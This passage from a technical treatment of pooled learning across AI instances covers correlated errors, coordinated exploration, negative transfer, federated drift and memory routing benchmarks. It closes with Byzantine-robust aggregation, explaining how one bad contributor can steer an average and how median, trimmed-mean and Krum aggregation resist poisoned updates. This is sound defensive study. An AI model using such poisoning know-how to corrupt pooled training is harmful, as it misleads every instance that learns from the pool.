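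But adding copies lowers the quality of the merged model when the total amount of data stays the same, according to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026), because each copy then learns from a smaller share. Increasing the data along with the number of copies avoids that problem, but the extra copies may still help little, as in the original DiLoCo experiments beyond 16 copies.

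## Redundant and diverse experience

Extra copies also help less when their records overlap. The batch-size calculations treated every example as independent, but a thousand delivery robots that cross the same square on the same wet morning don't collect a thousand independent examples of rain. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent records that would contain as much information as the overlapping set.

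Suppose n instances each estimate the same quantity, such as the gradient for one weight, and the collective averages their estimates. Each estimate has variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

1. The variance of the sum contains n individual variances of σ² and n(n−1) shared terms of ρσ².
2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n.
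3. An average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Instances (n) | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 88 | 49 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice in any one pair, makes 10,000 instances count as only 99 independent ones. If the gradient noise scale is 1,000, an update from 10,000 independent examples achieves 91% of the possible progress, but with this correlation it achieves 9%.

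The formula assumes that all estimates are equally noisy, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the correlation stays the same as the group grows. In real fleets, two cars in the same city have more in common than two cars on different continents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, show that if the correlation falls with group size as c × n^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, the effective size grows roughly as n^β/c, without limit. A collective might achieve this by continually expanding into new places, but probably not by adding instances to the same place. The driving curves already reflect any overlap in their recordings, so applying the formula's discount to them would count the same loss twice.

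### Why copies repeat one another

Copies with identical weights respond to the same input in the same way, so a thousand copies that encounter the same blocked doorway may all try the same detour and record the same failure. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, but their answers can still be very similar.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Using different models added little variety, since the average similarity between two models' answers was still 0.71 to 0.82.

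*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores overstate the problem. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. When 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river, but the rest included pickpockets and glaciers. Models can therefore produce alternatives, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. They also object that the original study had no human comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a comparison by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more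 than people's did.

Shared mistakes matter more for learning than shared metaphors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, gave 2.16. Adding more similar models could not raise the effective number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The effective number for human labellers was 5.79.

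Copies of a single model can be even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a seven-billion-weight model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced no more variety than one. On arithmetic problems, 30 copies working separately gave as much variety as about six independent ones, but discussion reduced this to 1.8. This shows that communication can itself make copies more alike, though it did little harm on the arithmetic problems because most of the lost variety was among wrong answers. Of the remedies they tested, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on variety.

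More capable models may not reduce this redundancy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Pooled learning has an advantage over voting because experience includes outcomes. If one instance finds the right answer and the outcome confirms it, the others can learn from it even if most of them were wrong.

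All these tests gave every model the same questions. Deployed copies serve different customers and drive on different roads, so their experience may be much less correlated than their answers to a shared test. The size of the difference is unknown, and even a small correlation matters when there are thousands of instances.

### How long a fleet waits for a rare event

Finding something new does not depend on averaging, so the ceiling of 1/ρ does not apply to it in the same way. Consider a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles, and cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year:

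| Cars | Average wait for one event | Average time to collect 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| 100 | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 100 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 days | 1 year |

These waits are averages. A fleet has a 63% chance of meeting the event within the average wait, and needs three times as long for a 95% chance. The calculation also assumes that the cars meet such events independently, but a single freak hailstorm could hit 500 cars and leave the fleet with 500 records of the same storm.

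A fleet soon learns what it can from any single kind of event, however rare, so it keeps gaining only if there are always rarer kinds to find. Suppose the most common kind of unusual situation occurs once in 10,000 miles, the second once in 40,000 and the kth once in 10,000 × k² miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet can expect to have met each of the 100 most common kinds at least once. The remaining kinds together still occur about once in a million miles. After 10 billion miles, the fleet can expect to have met 1,000 kinds, and the rest together occur about once in 10 million miles.

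A hundred times as much driving therefore makes unfamiliar situations ten times rarer, which is a power law with α = 0.5. If frequencies fall as k^(−s), with s above 1, the same reasoning gives α = 1 − 1/s. A heavier tail, with s closer to 1, makes progress slower but leaves more for each additional car to discover. This assumes that one example of each kind is enough to learn from. If the fleet needed 100, it would have to drive 100 times as far for the same result, but the exponent would stay the same.

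Copies that meet a rare situation may still not learn how to handle it. If a hundred copies meet the same overturned lorry and all make the same bad manoeuvre, they learn that this manoeuvre fails, but not which one works.

### Coordinated exploration

Instances that try different things in the same situation avoid this problem. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) studied simulated agents that learn in the same environment and share all their observations. They argue that efficient exploration requires agents to divide the possibilities among themselves, stick to a plan long enough to learn something, and respond to what the others find.

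One test had ten corridors with an unknown reward at the end of each, and an agent could not switch corridors after entering one. Some agents explored using optimism, a common method in which an agent goes wherever the reward might plausibly be highest. Because these agents all had the same information, they all chose the same corridor until enough results came back to make another look better. It took 100,000 optimistic agents to match the average performance of 100 agents that spread out.

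Random choice does not solve the problem if agents keep changing their guesses. In another test, agents started in the middle of a row of 100 positions, with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other. Agents that guessed the reward's location anew at every step wandered back and forth and almost never reached either end, no matter how many agents there were.

*Seed sampling* gives each agent a random number, z, that it keeps throughout. In the simplest case, an agent acts as if the reward for an option were:

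assumed reward = μ + s × z

Here μ is the best estimate from everyone's observations and s is the remaining uncertainty. If μ is 0 and s is 10, an agent with z = 1 acts as if the reward were 10, and one with z = −1 acts as if it were −10. So they try different options, and each sticks to its choice because its z stays the same. Once shared results move μ to 4 and reduce s to 1, the two agents assume rewards of 5 and 3 and behave much more alike. In the row of positions, about half the agents go left and half go right. When the first one reaches an end, any agent heading the wrong way turns around.

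In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network. Optimistic agents fell short of the best path's reward by 49.9% more than seeded agents did, and agents that kept redrawing their guesses fell short by 191% more than seeded agents.

*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended the method to neural networks. Each network trains on the shared records with its own fixed random noise added to the rewards, so the same records produce different behaviour. The task was to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. A hundred agents that followed an ordinary policy but took a random action 10% of the time never found any reward, because random pushes rarely add up to a full swing. Seeded agents learned quickly, and their average reward rose with the number of agents.

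These were small simulations, and the method requires more work from a collective of copies. The seeded agents used up to 30 networks with different weights, so the collective had to share records and train several networks instead of one. Giving language models different instructions is an easier way to vary their behaviour. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents with different assigned personas gave less similar answers and solved more tasks than agents that shared one persona. But at every level of diversity tested, answers became more alike as the number of agents grew.

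### Uploading only useful records

A collective can also reduce redundancy after its instances gather experience, by choosing what to pool. Chinchali, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Training Data for Continual Learning Between Robots and the Cloud*, estimated the cost of labelling images from ten self-driving cars that each drove four hours a day. Even if people labelled only 1% of the images, drawing boxes around objects would cost about $95,000 a month, and tracing exact outlines would cost $1.65 million.

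The HarvestNet system starts from a known weakness in a robot's vision network, such as mistaking traffic cones for people. Engineers supply a few example images, and a second, small network on the robot checks whether each new image is likely to show one of the objects they want. The robot keeps only the likely matches. People label these, and a central computer uses them to retrain the vision network and adjust the robot's selection rule. This cut storage, labelling time and computing time by 66% to 81%, and the resulting networks were 1.05 to 2.58 times as accurate as those trained with simpler ways of choosing images. But HarvestNet finds only the kinds of image engineers already know they need.

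Agents can select experiences to share by how surprising they are, without anyone naming the weakness in advance. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023) had simulated agents measure how wrong each prediction of future reward was. If an agent expects 2 points from an action, receives 1 and now expects 5 more, its prediction was off by 4. Agents sent roughly the most surprising tenth of their experiences to the others, which added them to their own training records. They learned faster and ended up performing better than agents that shared nothing, and sharing everything worked less well. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) found that selection also mattered with two agents. Sharing randomly chosen experiences gave no improvement over a single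 agent, while the best selection method cut the number of attempts needed by 51%.

Surprise is an imperfect guide to which data to share, because a broken sensor also produces surprising data. Instances that select data separately may also all send the same surprising examples. *Data Games* (2023) addresses this duplication by coordinating robots with small upload limits, so that the combined dataset comes close to a target mix, such as equal numbers of each type of object. The coordination takes some communication, but the collective avoids storing and labelling duplicates.

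### More of the same and more kinds

How much variety helps depends on the kind of variety. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for 36 product lines over about five years. The data could grow through a longer sales history for each product (T weeks) or through more products in the same category (N). In the paper's theoretical model, the avoidable error shrinks roughly as 1/√N + 1/√T.

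Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. In electronics, products with the longest histories were 34 percentage points less likely to have a large forecast error than those with at most 20 weeks of data. The difference fell to about 5 points after the researchers allowed for the general improvement in forecasting over the period, and they think the true effect lies between the two figures. Having more products made little difference to the forecasts in most lines. Forecasts for clothing, shoes, kitchenware and computers improved at first with more products and then levelled off, while forecasts for home products were worse in larger categories.

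The formula suggests why. Going from 5,000 products to 10,000 lowers 1/√N only from 0.014 to 0.010, while going from 20 weeks to 100 lowers 1/√T from 0.22 to 0.10. A few thousand products are enough to reveal patterns that they all share, such as a rise in sales before Christmas, but data on other products reveals little about what makes a particular one sell. Amazon's forecasters did not even train on all the data they had.

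The results are correlations from one use of data at one company. They also bear on the policy debate over whether large firms' data give them a self-reinforcing advantage, and Amazon has an interest in that debate. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and his coauthors worked there as employees or contractors.

The study shows that adding new kinds of experience is not always better than adding more of the same kind. Sales data from another week show the same product in new circumstances, while data from another product mostly repeat shared patterns and add details specific to that product. AI copies that pool their experience likewise gain most from new situations within the work they already do, such as rare events on the road for copies that drive.

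When instances work in different environments or on different tasks, their records are less redundant, but one instance's lesson can also be wrong for another. Reducing the correlation from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ceiling on effective sample size from 100 to 1,000, but only if all the instances are estimating the same thing. If half the robots work in warehouses that need one gripper setting and half in warehouses that need the opposite, averaging their lessons gives a poor compromise. Seed sampling avoids this problem by varying what agents try while the environment stays the same. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the method assumes identical environments.

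## When pooling lessons from different tasks does harm

*Negative transfer* occurs when lessons from one task worsen performance on another. In a collective of copies, this can happen while the network trains, if two tasks pull its weights in opposite directions, or later, when new training overwrites an old skill. It can also happen without training, when a copy reads a misleading entry in a shared memory.

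### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Two tasks conflict if a change of weights that reduces the error on one raises the error on the other. To test for this, a training program multiplies the two tasks' gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. A negative sum means the tasks conflict. For example, if a network has two weights and the gradients are (2, 1) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1, so the tasks conflict.

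*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a standard remedy, PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other's. Task A's gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5). Its dot product with task B's gradient is now zero, so a small step along it no longer harms task B. But PCGrad has to compute a separate gradient for every task and compare them in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tasks. Averaging avoids this growth.

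Comparing two tasks' gradients over the whole network can also miss conflicts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes a language model trained on mathematics and question answering together. Overall, the two gradients were close to unrelated throughout training, yet the model later got worse at mathematics. The gradients consistently opposed each other in some parts of the network and agreed in others, and these effects cancelled out in the total.

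According to *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), tasks interfere with each other much more when a model learns by imitating example answers than when it learns from rewards. Imitation pushes many of the same weights hard towards fixed targets. The reward method compares several attempts at the same problem, so whatever the attempts have in common largely cancels out of the update.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model that learned only mathematics from rewards with one that learned several subjects. Each made 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The broader training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on three. Chance could easily produce a 16–11 split, so this is only weak evidence of a net benefit. Any overall harm was small.

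Uneven amounts of data can make a conflict between tasks worse, because the task with the most examples dominates the updates. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists this imbalance among the causes of negative transfer. If 95 robots pack boxes and five fix machines, the shared policy will mostly favor packing wherever the two jobs call for different actions.

### New training that overwrites old skills

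A model trained on two tasks together at least reaches a compromise between them. If it trains on one after the other, the second can erase what it learned from the first, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose one kind of warehouse needs a certain model weight to be 0.8 and another kind needs it to be 0.2. Training on equal amounts of data from both leaves the weight near 0.5. Training on the first and then the second leaves it near 0.2, because nothing in the second set of data moves it back toward 0.8.

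*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that language models trained on a series of new instructions lose some of their specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Even successfully correcting a single fact can damage unrelated abilities. When copies share weights, they all lose the old skill at once, including those that never do the new task. A central trainer can reduce the loss by mixing old records into each new round of training, but this requires storing the records and using computation to train on them again.

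A written memory avoids this kind of overwriting, but new entries can still crowd old ones out of the search results. The survey calls this *functional forgetting*.

### Lessons that mislead another reader

Cheng and colleagues measured how much a lesson that helps on one kind of task can hurt on others. Their agent repaired faulty programs from nine families, such as programs that mishandled boundary values or put results in the wrong order. A lesson entered the memory only after it had passed tests on its own family. The agent scored 0.775 out of 1 without lessons, 0.713 when it applied the accepted lessons to every family, and 0.816 when it applied each lesson only to the family it came from. The lesson about boundary values raised scores on its own family by 0.398 but lowered them on four others by 0.117 to 0.461.

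In a longer version of the test, the agent scored 0.862 with a lesson from the right family, 0.764 with its original instruction and 0.686 with a lesson from the wrong family. On these figures, a search that always returns a lesson must pick the right family about 44% of the time to match the original instruction's score. A stronger model scored between 0.909 and 0.916 with each kind of memory and without any, perhaps because it already had most of the information in the lessons.

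Lessons from one model can also fail to suit another, even on the same kind of task. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a memory built by a larger one, Qwen-2.5-32B. They also tried a memory built from contrasts, where a program compares two models' attempts at the same problem and writes down what to do and what to avoid. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

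| Model and memory | Competition maths | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 52.2 | 85.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, its own | 60.0 | 86.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, larger model's | 50.6 | 86.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, contrasts | 67.0 | 87.4 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 27.4 | 73.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, its own | 29.2 | 63.2 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, larger model's | 18.8 | 56.6 | 34.1 |
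| Llama-3-8B, contrasts | 42.4 | 74.4 | 48.8 |

With the larger model's memory, Llama scored well below its baseline on both kinds of mathematics, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored below its baseline in programming. Chang and colleagues think such a memory mixes knowledge of the task with the reasoning habits of the model that wrote it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama also got worse at school mathematics with its own memory.

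In the test with simulated bank customers, by contrast, each model gained from the other's lessons. Those lessons recorded a bank's rules, which are the same for every model, while a method for solving equations may help only a model that can carry it out. Copies of one model avoid this mismatch, but a lesson can still be wrong for the user. ShareMem's agents, for example, followed the preferences of people other than the user they were serving.

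Contrasting attempts made the memory useful to both models, but not all of the gain came from pooling. When Qwen-2.5-7B contrasted only its own attempts, it solved 73.3% of the programming problems, almost as many as with the shared memory. Adding the second model helped more in competition mathematics, where Qwen-2.5-7B solved only 58.4% of the problems using contrasts between its own attempts.

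### When pooling beats learning alone

Even accurate lessons do harm if the tasks differ too much, and a short calculation shows where the threshold lies. Suppose each instance has to estimate one number, such as the best grip force for its own warehouse, from m examples, each with noise of variance σ². A given instance's true value lies a distance δ from the average of all n true values.

1. An instance that learns alone averages its own m examples, so its expected squared error is σ²/m.
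2. If all n instances pool their examples, the noise falls to σ²/(nm). But the result now estimates the average warehouse, which adds a squared error of δ².
3. Pooling is better when δ² + σ²/(nm) is smaller than σ²/m, which gives:

pool if δ² < (σ²/m) × (1 − 1/n)

Pooling reduces the error from noise, which statisticians call *variance*, but adds systematic error, which they call *bias*. With σ² = 1, m = 100 and n = 100, the limit on δ² is 0.0099, so pooling helps the instance only if its task lies within about 0.1 of the average. Pooling cuts the instance's error from 0.01 to 0.0026 at a distance of 0.05, but raises it to 0.0401 at a distance of 0.2.

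The next table keeps σ² at 1 and n at 100, and puts the instance at a distance of 0.1 from the average.

| Examples per instance (m) | Error alone | Error pooled | Largest δ at which pooling helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01001 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010001 | 0.01 |

Instances with few examples gain most from pooling because their own estimates are so noisy that even a biased average is more accurate. Pooling cuts the error of an instance with 10 examples by a factor of nine, but makes the error of one with 1,000 examples ten times as large. If each instance has 100 examples, the largest acceptable δ² is 0.005 for two instances, and adding more instances never raises it above 0.01.

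*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) works through a similar choice for hospitals that estimate how well a treatment works. The noise had a variance of 10, and the hospitals' true values had a variance of 1. With five cases each, three hospitals had an error of 2 when they worked alone and 1.3 when they pooled their data. With 25 cases each, the error was 0.4 alone and 0.8 pooled. Pooling stops helping at 10 cases each, the ratio of the two variances, however many hospitals take part. By this calculation, pooling dissimilar tasks helps learners with little experience but harms them once they have enough of their own.

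The calculation considers only full pooling or none. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, one of these two extremes is always within a constant factor of the lowest error any method can achieve. Since δ isn't known in advance, the paper suggests training both ways and keeping whichever does better on test data. But a factor of two or three matters in practice, and neural networks do not have bowl-shaped error functions, so partial pooling may still help. For example, two warehouses that need different grip forces can still share what their robots learn about recognising boxes.

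### Client drift in federated learning

When copies train separately between merges, differences between their data also distort the result. In federated averaging, each participant's weights move towards the values that best fit its own data during the local steps, and the average of the participants' weights may be far from the best weights for the group. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this *client drift* in *SCAFFOLD*.

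Suppose the error depends on one weight, x, and is 9x² for the first participant and (x − 10)² for the second. The total error is lowest at x = 1, where it is 90. If both participants train all the way to their own best values, 0 and 10, the server averages these to 5, where the total error is 250.

SCAFFOLD corrects each local step with an estimate of what the rest of the group would want:

corrected gradient = gᵢ − cᵢ + c

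Here gᵢ is the participant's current gradient, cᵢ is its typical gradient from the last time it took part, and c is the average for the whole group. At x = 5, the gradients are 90 and −10, with an average of 40. The second participant would normally move towards 10, but its corrected gradient is −10 − (−10) + 40 = 40, which moves it towards 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated participants that learned to recognise handwritten characters. A fifth of the participants took part in each round. When their data were least similar, each participant had only a few kinds of character. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 50% accuracy. In the last two methods listed, participants made five passes over their own data in each round.

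| Method | No similarity | 10% similar | Identical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared gradient step per round | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| Federated averaging | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 152 | 20 | 10 |

SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic in each round because participants exchange the correction as well as the weights. Each participant must also store its own correction between rounds. In the case with no similarity, SCAFFOLD's 152 rounds move about as much data as 304 ordinary ones, only slightly less than the 317 rounds needed with single gradient steps. Making one local pass instead of five reduced SCAFFOLD's total to 77 rounds.

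Correcting for drift also has limits. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* that adding participants reduces the work each one has to do, but only up to a certain number of participants. They also found a small bias that remains however many take part. But drift does not always need correcting. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) reports that participants' drifts nearly cancelled out on several datasets. When that happens, differences in their data do not slow learning.

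Even a perfect correction yields only the best compromise. At x = 1, the second participant has an error of 81, although it could reach zero on its own.

### One history for seven kinds of work

Language-model agents face the same choice when they decide whose past work to read. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces CL-Bench, a test of whether agents get better at a job by doing it. It covers six kinds of work: repairing code, mapping radio signals, estimating disease risk, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Each has a hidden pattern that a model could not have learned in training. In the database, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries, but halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent remembers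 becomes wrong.

The benchmark measures learning by running the same system with and without its past experience:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, when it used a plain record of everything that had happened. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it edited itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with a plain record, 8.6% with the most expensive memory system and 20.2% with another memory system. Asawa and colleagues found that stored experience often did harm, because agents drew false generalisations from it or held on to outdated beliefs.

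CL-Bench keeps a separate history for each kind of work. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta (2026) shuffled 301 CL-Bench problems together with 97 banking conversations and gave the 398 tasks to four models in five different orders. In one condition, all tasks shared a single history. In another, a language model called the *router* read each new task and either assigned it to an existing cluster with its own history or started a new cluster. In the full system, the router also chose among five kinds of memory for each new cluster, including plain histories, written strategies and statistical models for forecasting. The router received no labels showing which kind of work a task came from.

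| Model | Gain, one history | Gain, separate histories | Gain, full routing | Cost: no memory / one history / full routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9% | 22.9% | 26.5% | $40 / $200 / $61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3% | 30.7% | 38.1% | $89 / $456 / $126 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 15.9% | 20.7% | $129 / $709 / $223 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.9% | 19.3% | 26.5% | $162 / $914 / $317 |

A single history cost about five times as much as no memory, but did barely better for three of the models and slightly worse for Opus 5. Compared with the single history, full routing raised reward by 15% to 30% of the attainable maximum and cut the cost by 65% to 72%, mainly because the models had less irrelevant text to read. Full routing still cost 41% to 96% more than no memory.

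Separate histories account for almost four fifths of the improvement in gain. Part of this may come from extra space, because each cluster could hold 100,000 tokens, as many as the entire mixed history. When the mixed history filled up, it dropped its oldest entries even if they were still useful. Clusters gave no consistent benefit to a memory that already searched for the most similar past task, which suggests that selective reading can provide some of the same benefit.

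The test is also easier than a real collective's problem in some respects. Poker and banking are easy to tell apart, but a real collective may need to distinguish between two customers of the same bank, whose differences may be less visible. The tasks ran one at a time, so the experiment did not test many instances updating a cluster at once. It also did not test different models sharing a cluster.

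### What separation gives up

Clusters protect an instance from unsuitable lessons by reducing the number of instances it learns from. In the earlier example with α = 0.4, each instance made 6.3 avoidable errors a day in a pool of 1,000 and 15.8 in a pool of 100. Splitting the thousand into ten equal clusters can give each instance as many as 9.5 more errors a day, so it is worthwhile only if mixing the clusters would do more harm than that. In general, k equal clusters multiply the reducible error by up to k^α. For ten clusters, that factor is 2.5 with α = 0.4 and 1.26 with α = 0.1. The increase is smaller if much of the experience in other clusters was irrelevant.

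Routers can group tasks too broadly or too finely. In Meta's test, Gemini put three poker opponents with different habits into one cluster in three of the five runs. In one run, Opus 4.7 spread the 97 banking conversations over 86 clusters, so most conversations shared a cluster with almost no others that could provide lessons. Assigning tasks by their true source raised reward by about one percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but by seven for the other two models. Cheng and colleagues found a similar loss in code repair, where the average score fell from 0.848 with known task families to 0.810 with a learned router.

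Specialised modules apply the same idea to weights. The main network stays fixed, and each kind of task has its own module, a small set of added weights, so training on a new task cannot overwrite another task's module. But each module learns only from its own task, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that tasks can be sent to the wrong module and that modules can conflict when engineers merge them.

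With personal layers, all instances share most of the network, and each trains a few final layers on its own experience. The shared layers can still learn from the whole collective, so this loses less of the benefit of pooling than separate networks would. But the personal layers learn only from one instance's records, so they suit a novice poorly because it has few records to learn from.

A collective can also keep the whole pool and let each member decide how much weight to give the others. Donahue and Kleinberg calculated the best possible weights for three small hospitals with 30 cases each and a large one with 300. Each small hospital's error fell from 0.333 alone to 0.269, and the large one's from 0.0333 to 0.0325. But each hospital needed a separate weight for every other hospital, and choosing the weights required knowing how much hospitals differ in general. If all four had been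 identical, pooling their 390 cases would have reduced every error to 0.026. The small hospitals therefore got about a fifth of the gain they would have had in that case, and the large one about a tenth.

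## The cost of checking contributions before they are pooled

Pooling can also do harm when all the instances do the same task, if some of their records are wrong. A robot's camera may slip out of position, a program may label failures as successes, or an outsider may plant false records. A larger collective receives more such records, and averaging does not protect against them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad contributor can move the average of any number of contributions to any value. (Computer scientists call a machine *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack.) To make the average of n contributions equal U, an attacker who knows the other contributions only has to send n × U minus their sum.

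Suppose four honest instances propose to change a weight by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 units, and a fifth instance sends another value. The table compares the mean with the median (the middle value) and with a *trimmed mean*, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three.

| Fifth value | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
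| −100 | −19.1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

The median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean between 0.97 and 1.2, whatever the fifth instance sends. These methods are called *robust aggregation* because a minority of faulty or hostile contributors cannot control the result.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) take the median or trimmed mean of the contributed gradients separately for each weight in the network. The median doesn't require an estimate of how many contributors are bad, but the trimmed mean requires an upper limit for their share, because at least that share of the values must be dropped from each end.

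Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on 40 machines that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Two of the machines had wrong labels, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. Their gradients were moderate in size, so a check for extreme values could easily have missed them. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

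### Krum

Krum, the method that Blanchard and colleagues propose, compares whole contributions instead of single weights. Engineers first choose f, the largest number of bad contributors they want to withstand. The server then does the following:

1. It measures the squared distance between every two contributions, which is the sum of their squared differences over all weights.
2. It gives each contribution a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
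3. It updates the network with the lowest-scoring contribution and ignores the others.

In the example with a fifth value of 100 and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for the value 1.0, 0.10 for 1.1, 0.13 for 0.8, 0.41 for 1.5 and more than 19,000 for 100, so Krum picks 1.0.

Krum's score leaves out distant contributions because attackers could use them to collude. Suppose five honest instances send values around 1.1, one attacker sends 100, and another sends 17.6, which is the average of all seven. The value closest to the average always has the smallest total squared distance to the rest, so a method that counted every distance would pick 17.6. With f = 2, Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours and picks an honest value.

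For n instances, f of them bad, Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so five instances can tolerate one bad contributor and 100 can tolerate 48. The proof also requires the honest gradients to be accurate enough, and for a fixed share of bad contributors, the required accuracy rises in proportion to the number of instances.

The computing time grows with the square of n, because the server compares every pair of contributions, weight by weight. The server can therefore have pairwise work to do even when the copies never talk to one another. The median avoids this, since its computing time grows only in proportion to n.

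Krum also gives up much of the benefit of pooling, because each update uses one instance's gradient with all its noise. Engineers usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring contributions. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. It measures the worst-case squared error as a multiple of the variance among the honest contributions. If 100 of 1,000 instances are bad, this multiple is at least 1.24 for Krum and at least 0.5 for MultiKrum, and no method can guarantee less than 0.125. This last limit is f/(n − 2f), where f of the n instances are bad, so it stays the same as the collective grows if the share of bad instances doesn't change.

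### Why more instances stop helping

Yin and colleagues worked out what this means for learning. If a share p of n instances is bad and each instance has m examples, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is:

error ≈ p/√m + 1/√(nm)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate when the error function is strongly bowl-shaped, and no method can do better. The median adds a term of 1/m, which matters only when each instance has few examples. The table sets m to 100 and the constants to 1.

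| Instances (n) | No bad contributors | 1% bad | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 | 0.0150 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0051 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |

When honest instances each learn from m examples, their estimates scatter around the true value by about 1/√m. A bad instance can submit a value near the edge of that scatter, always on the same side, without standing out. As more honest instances join, their random errors average out, but this bias doesn't.

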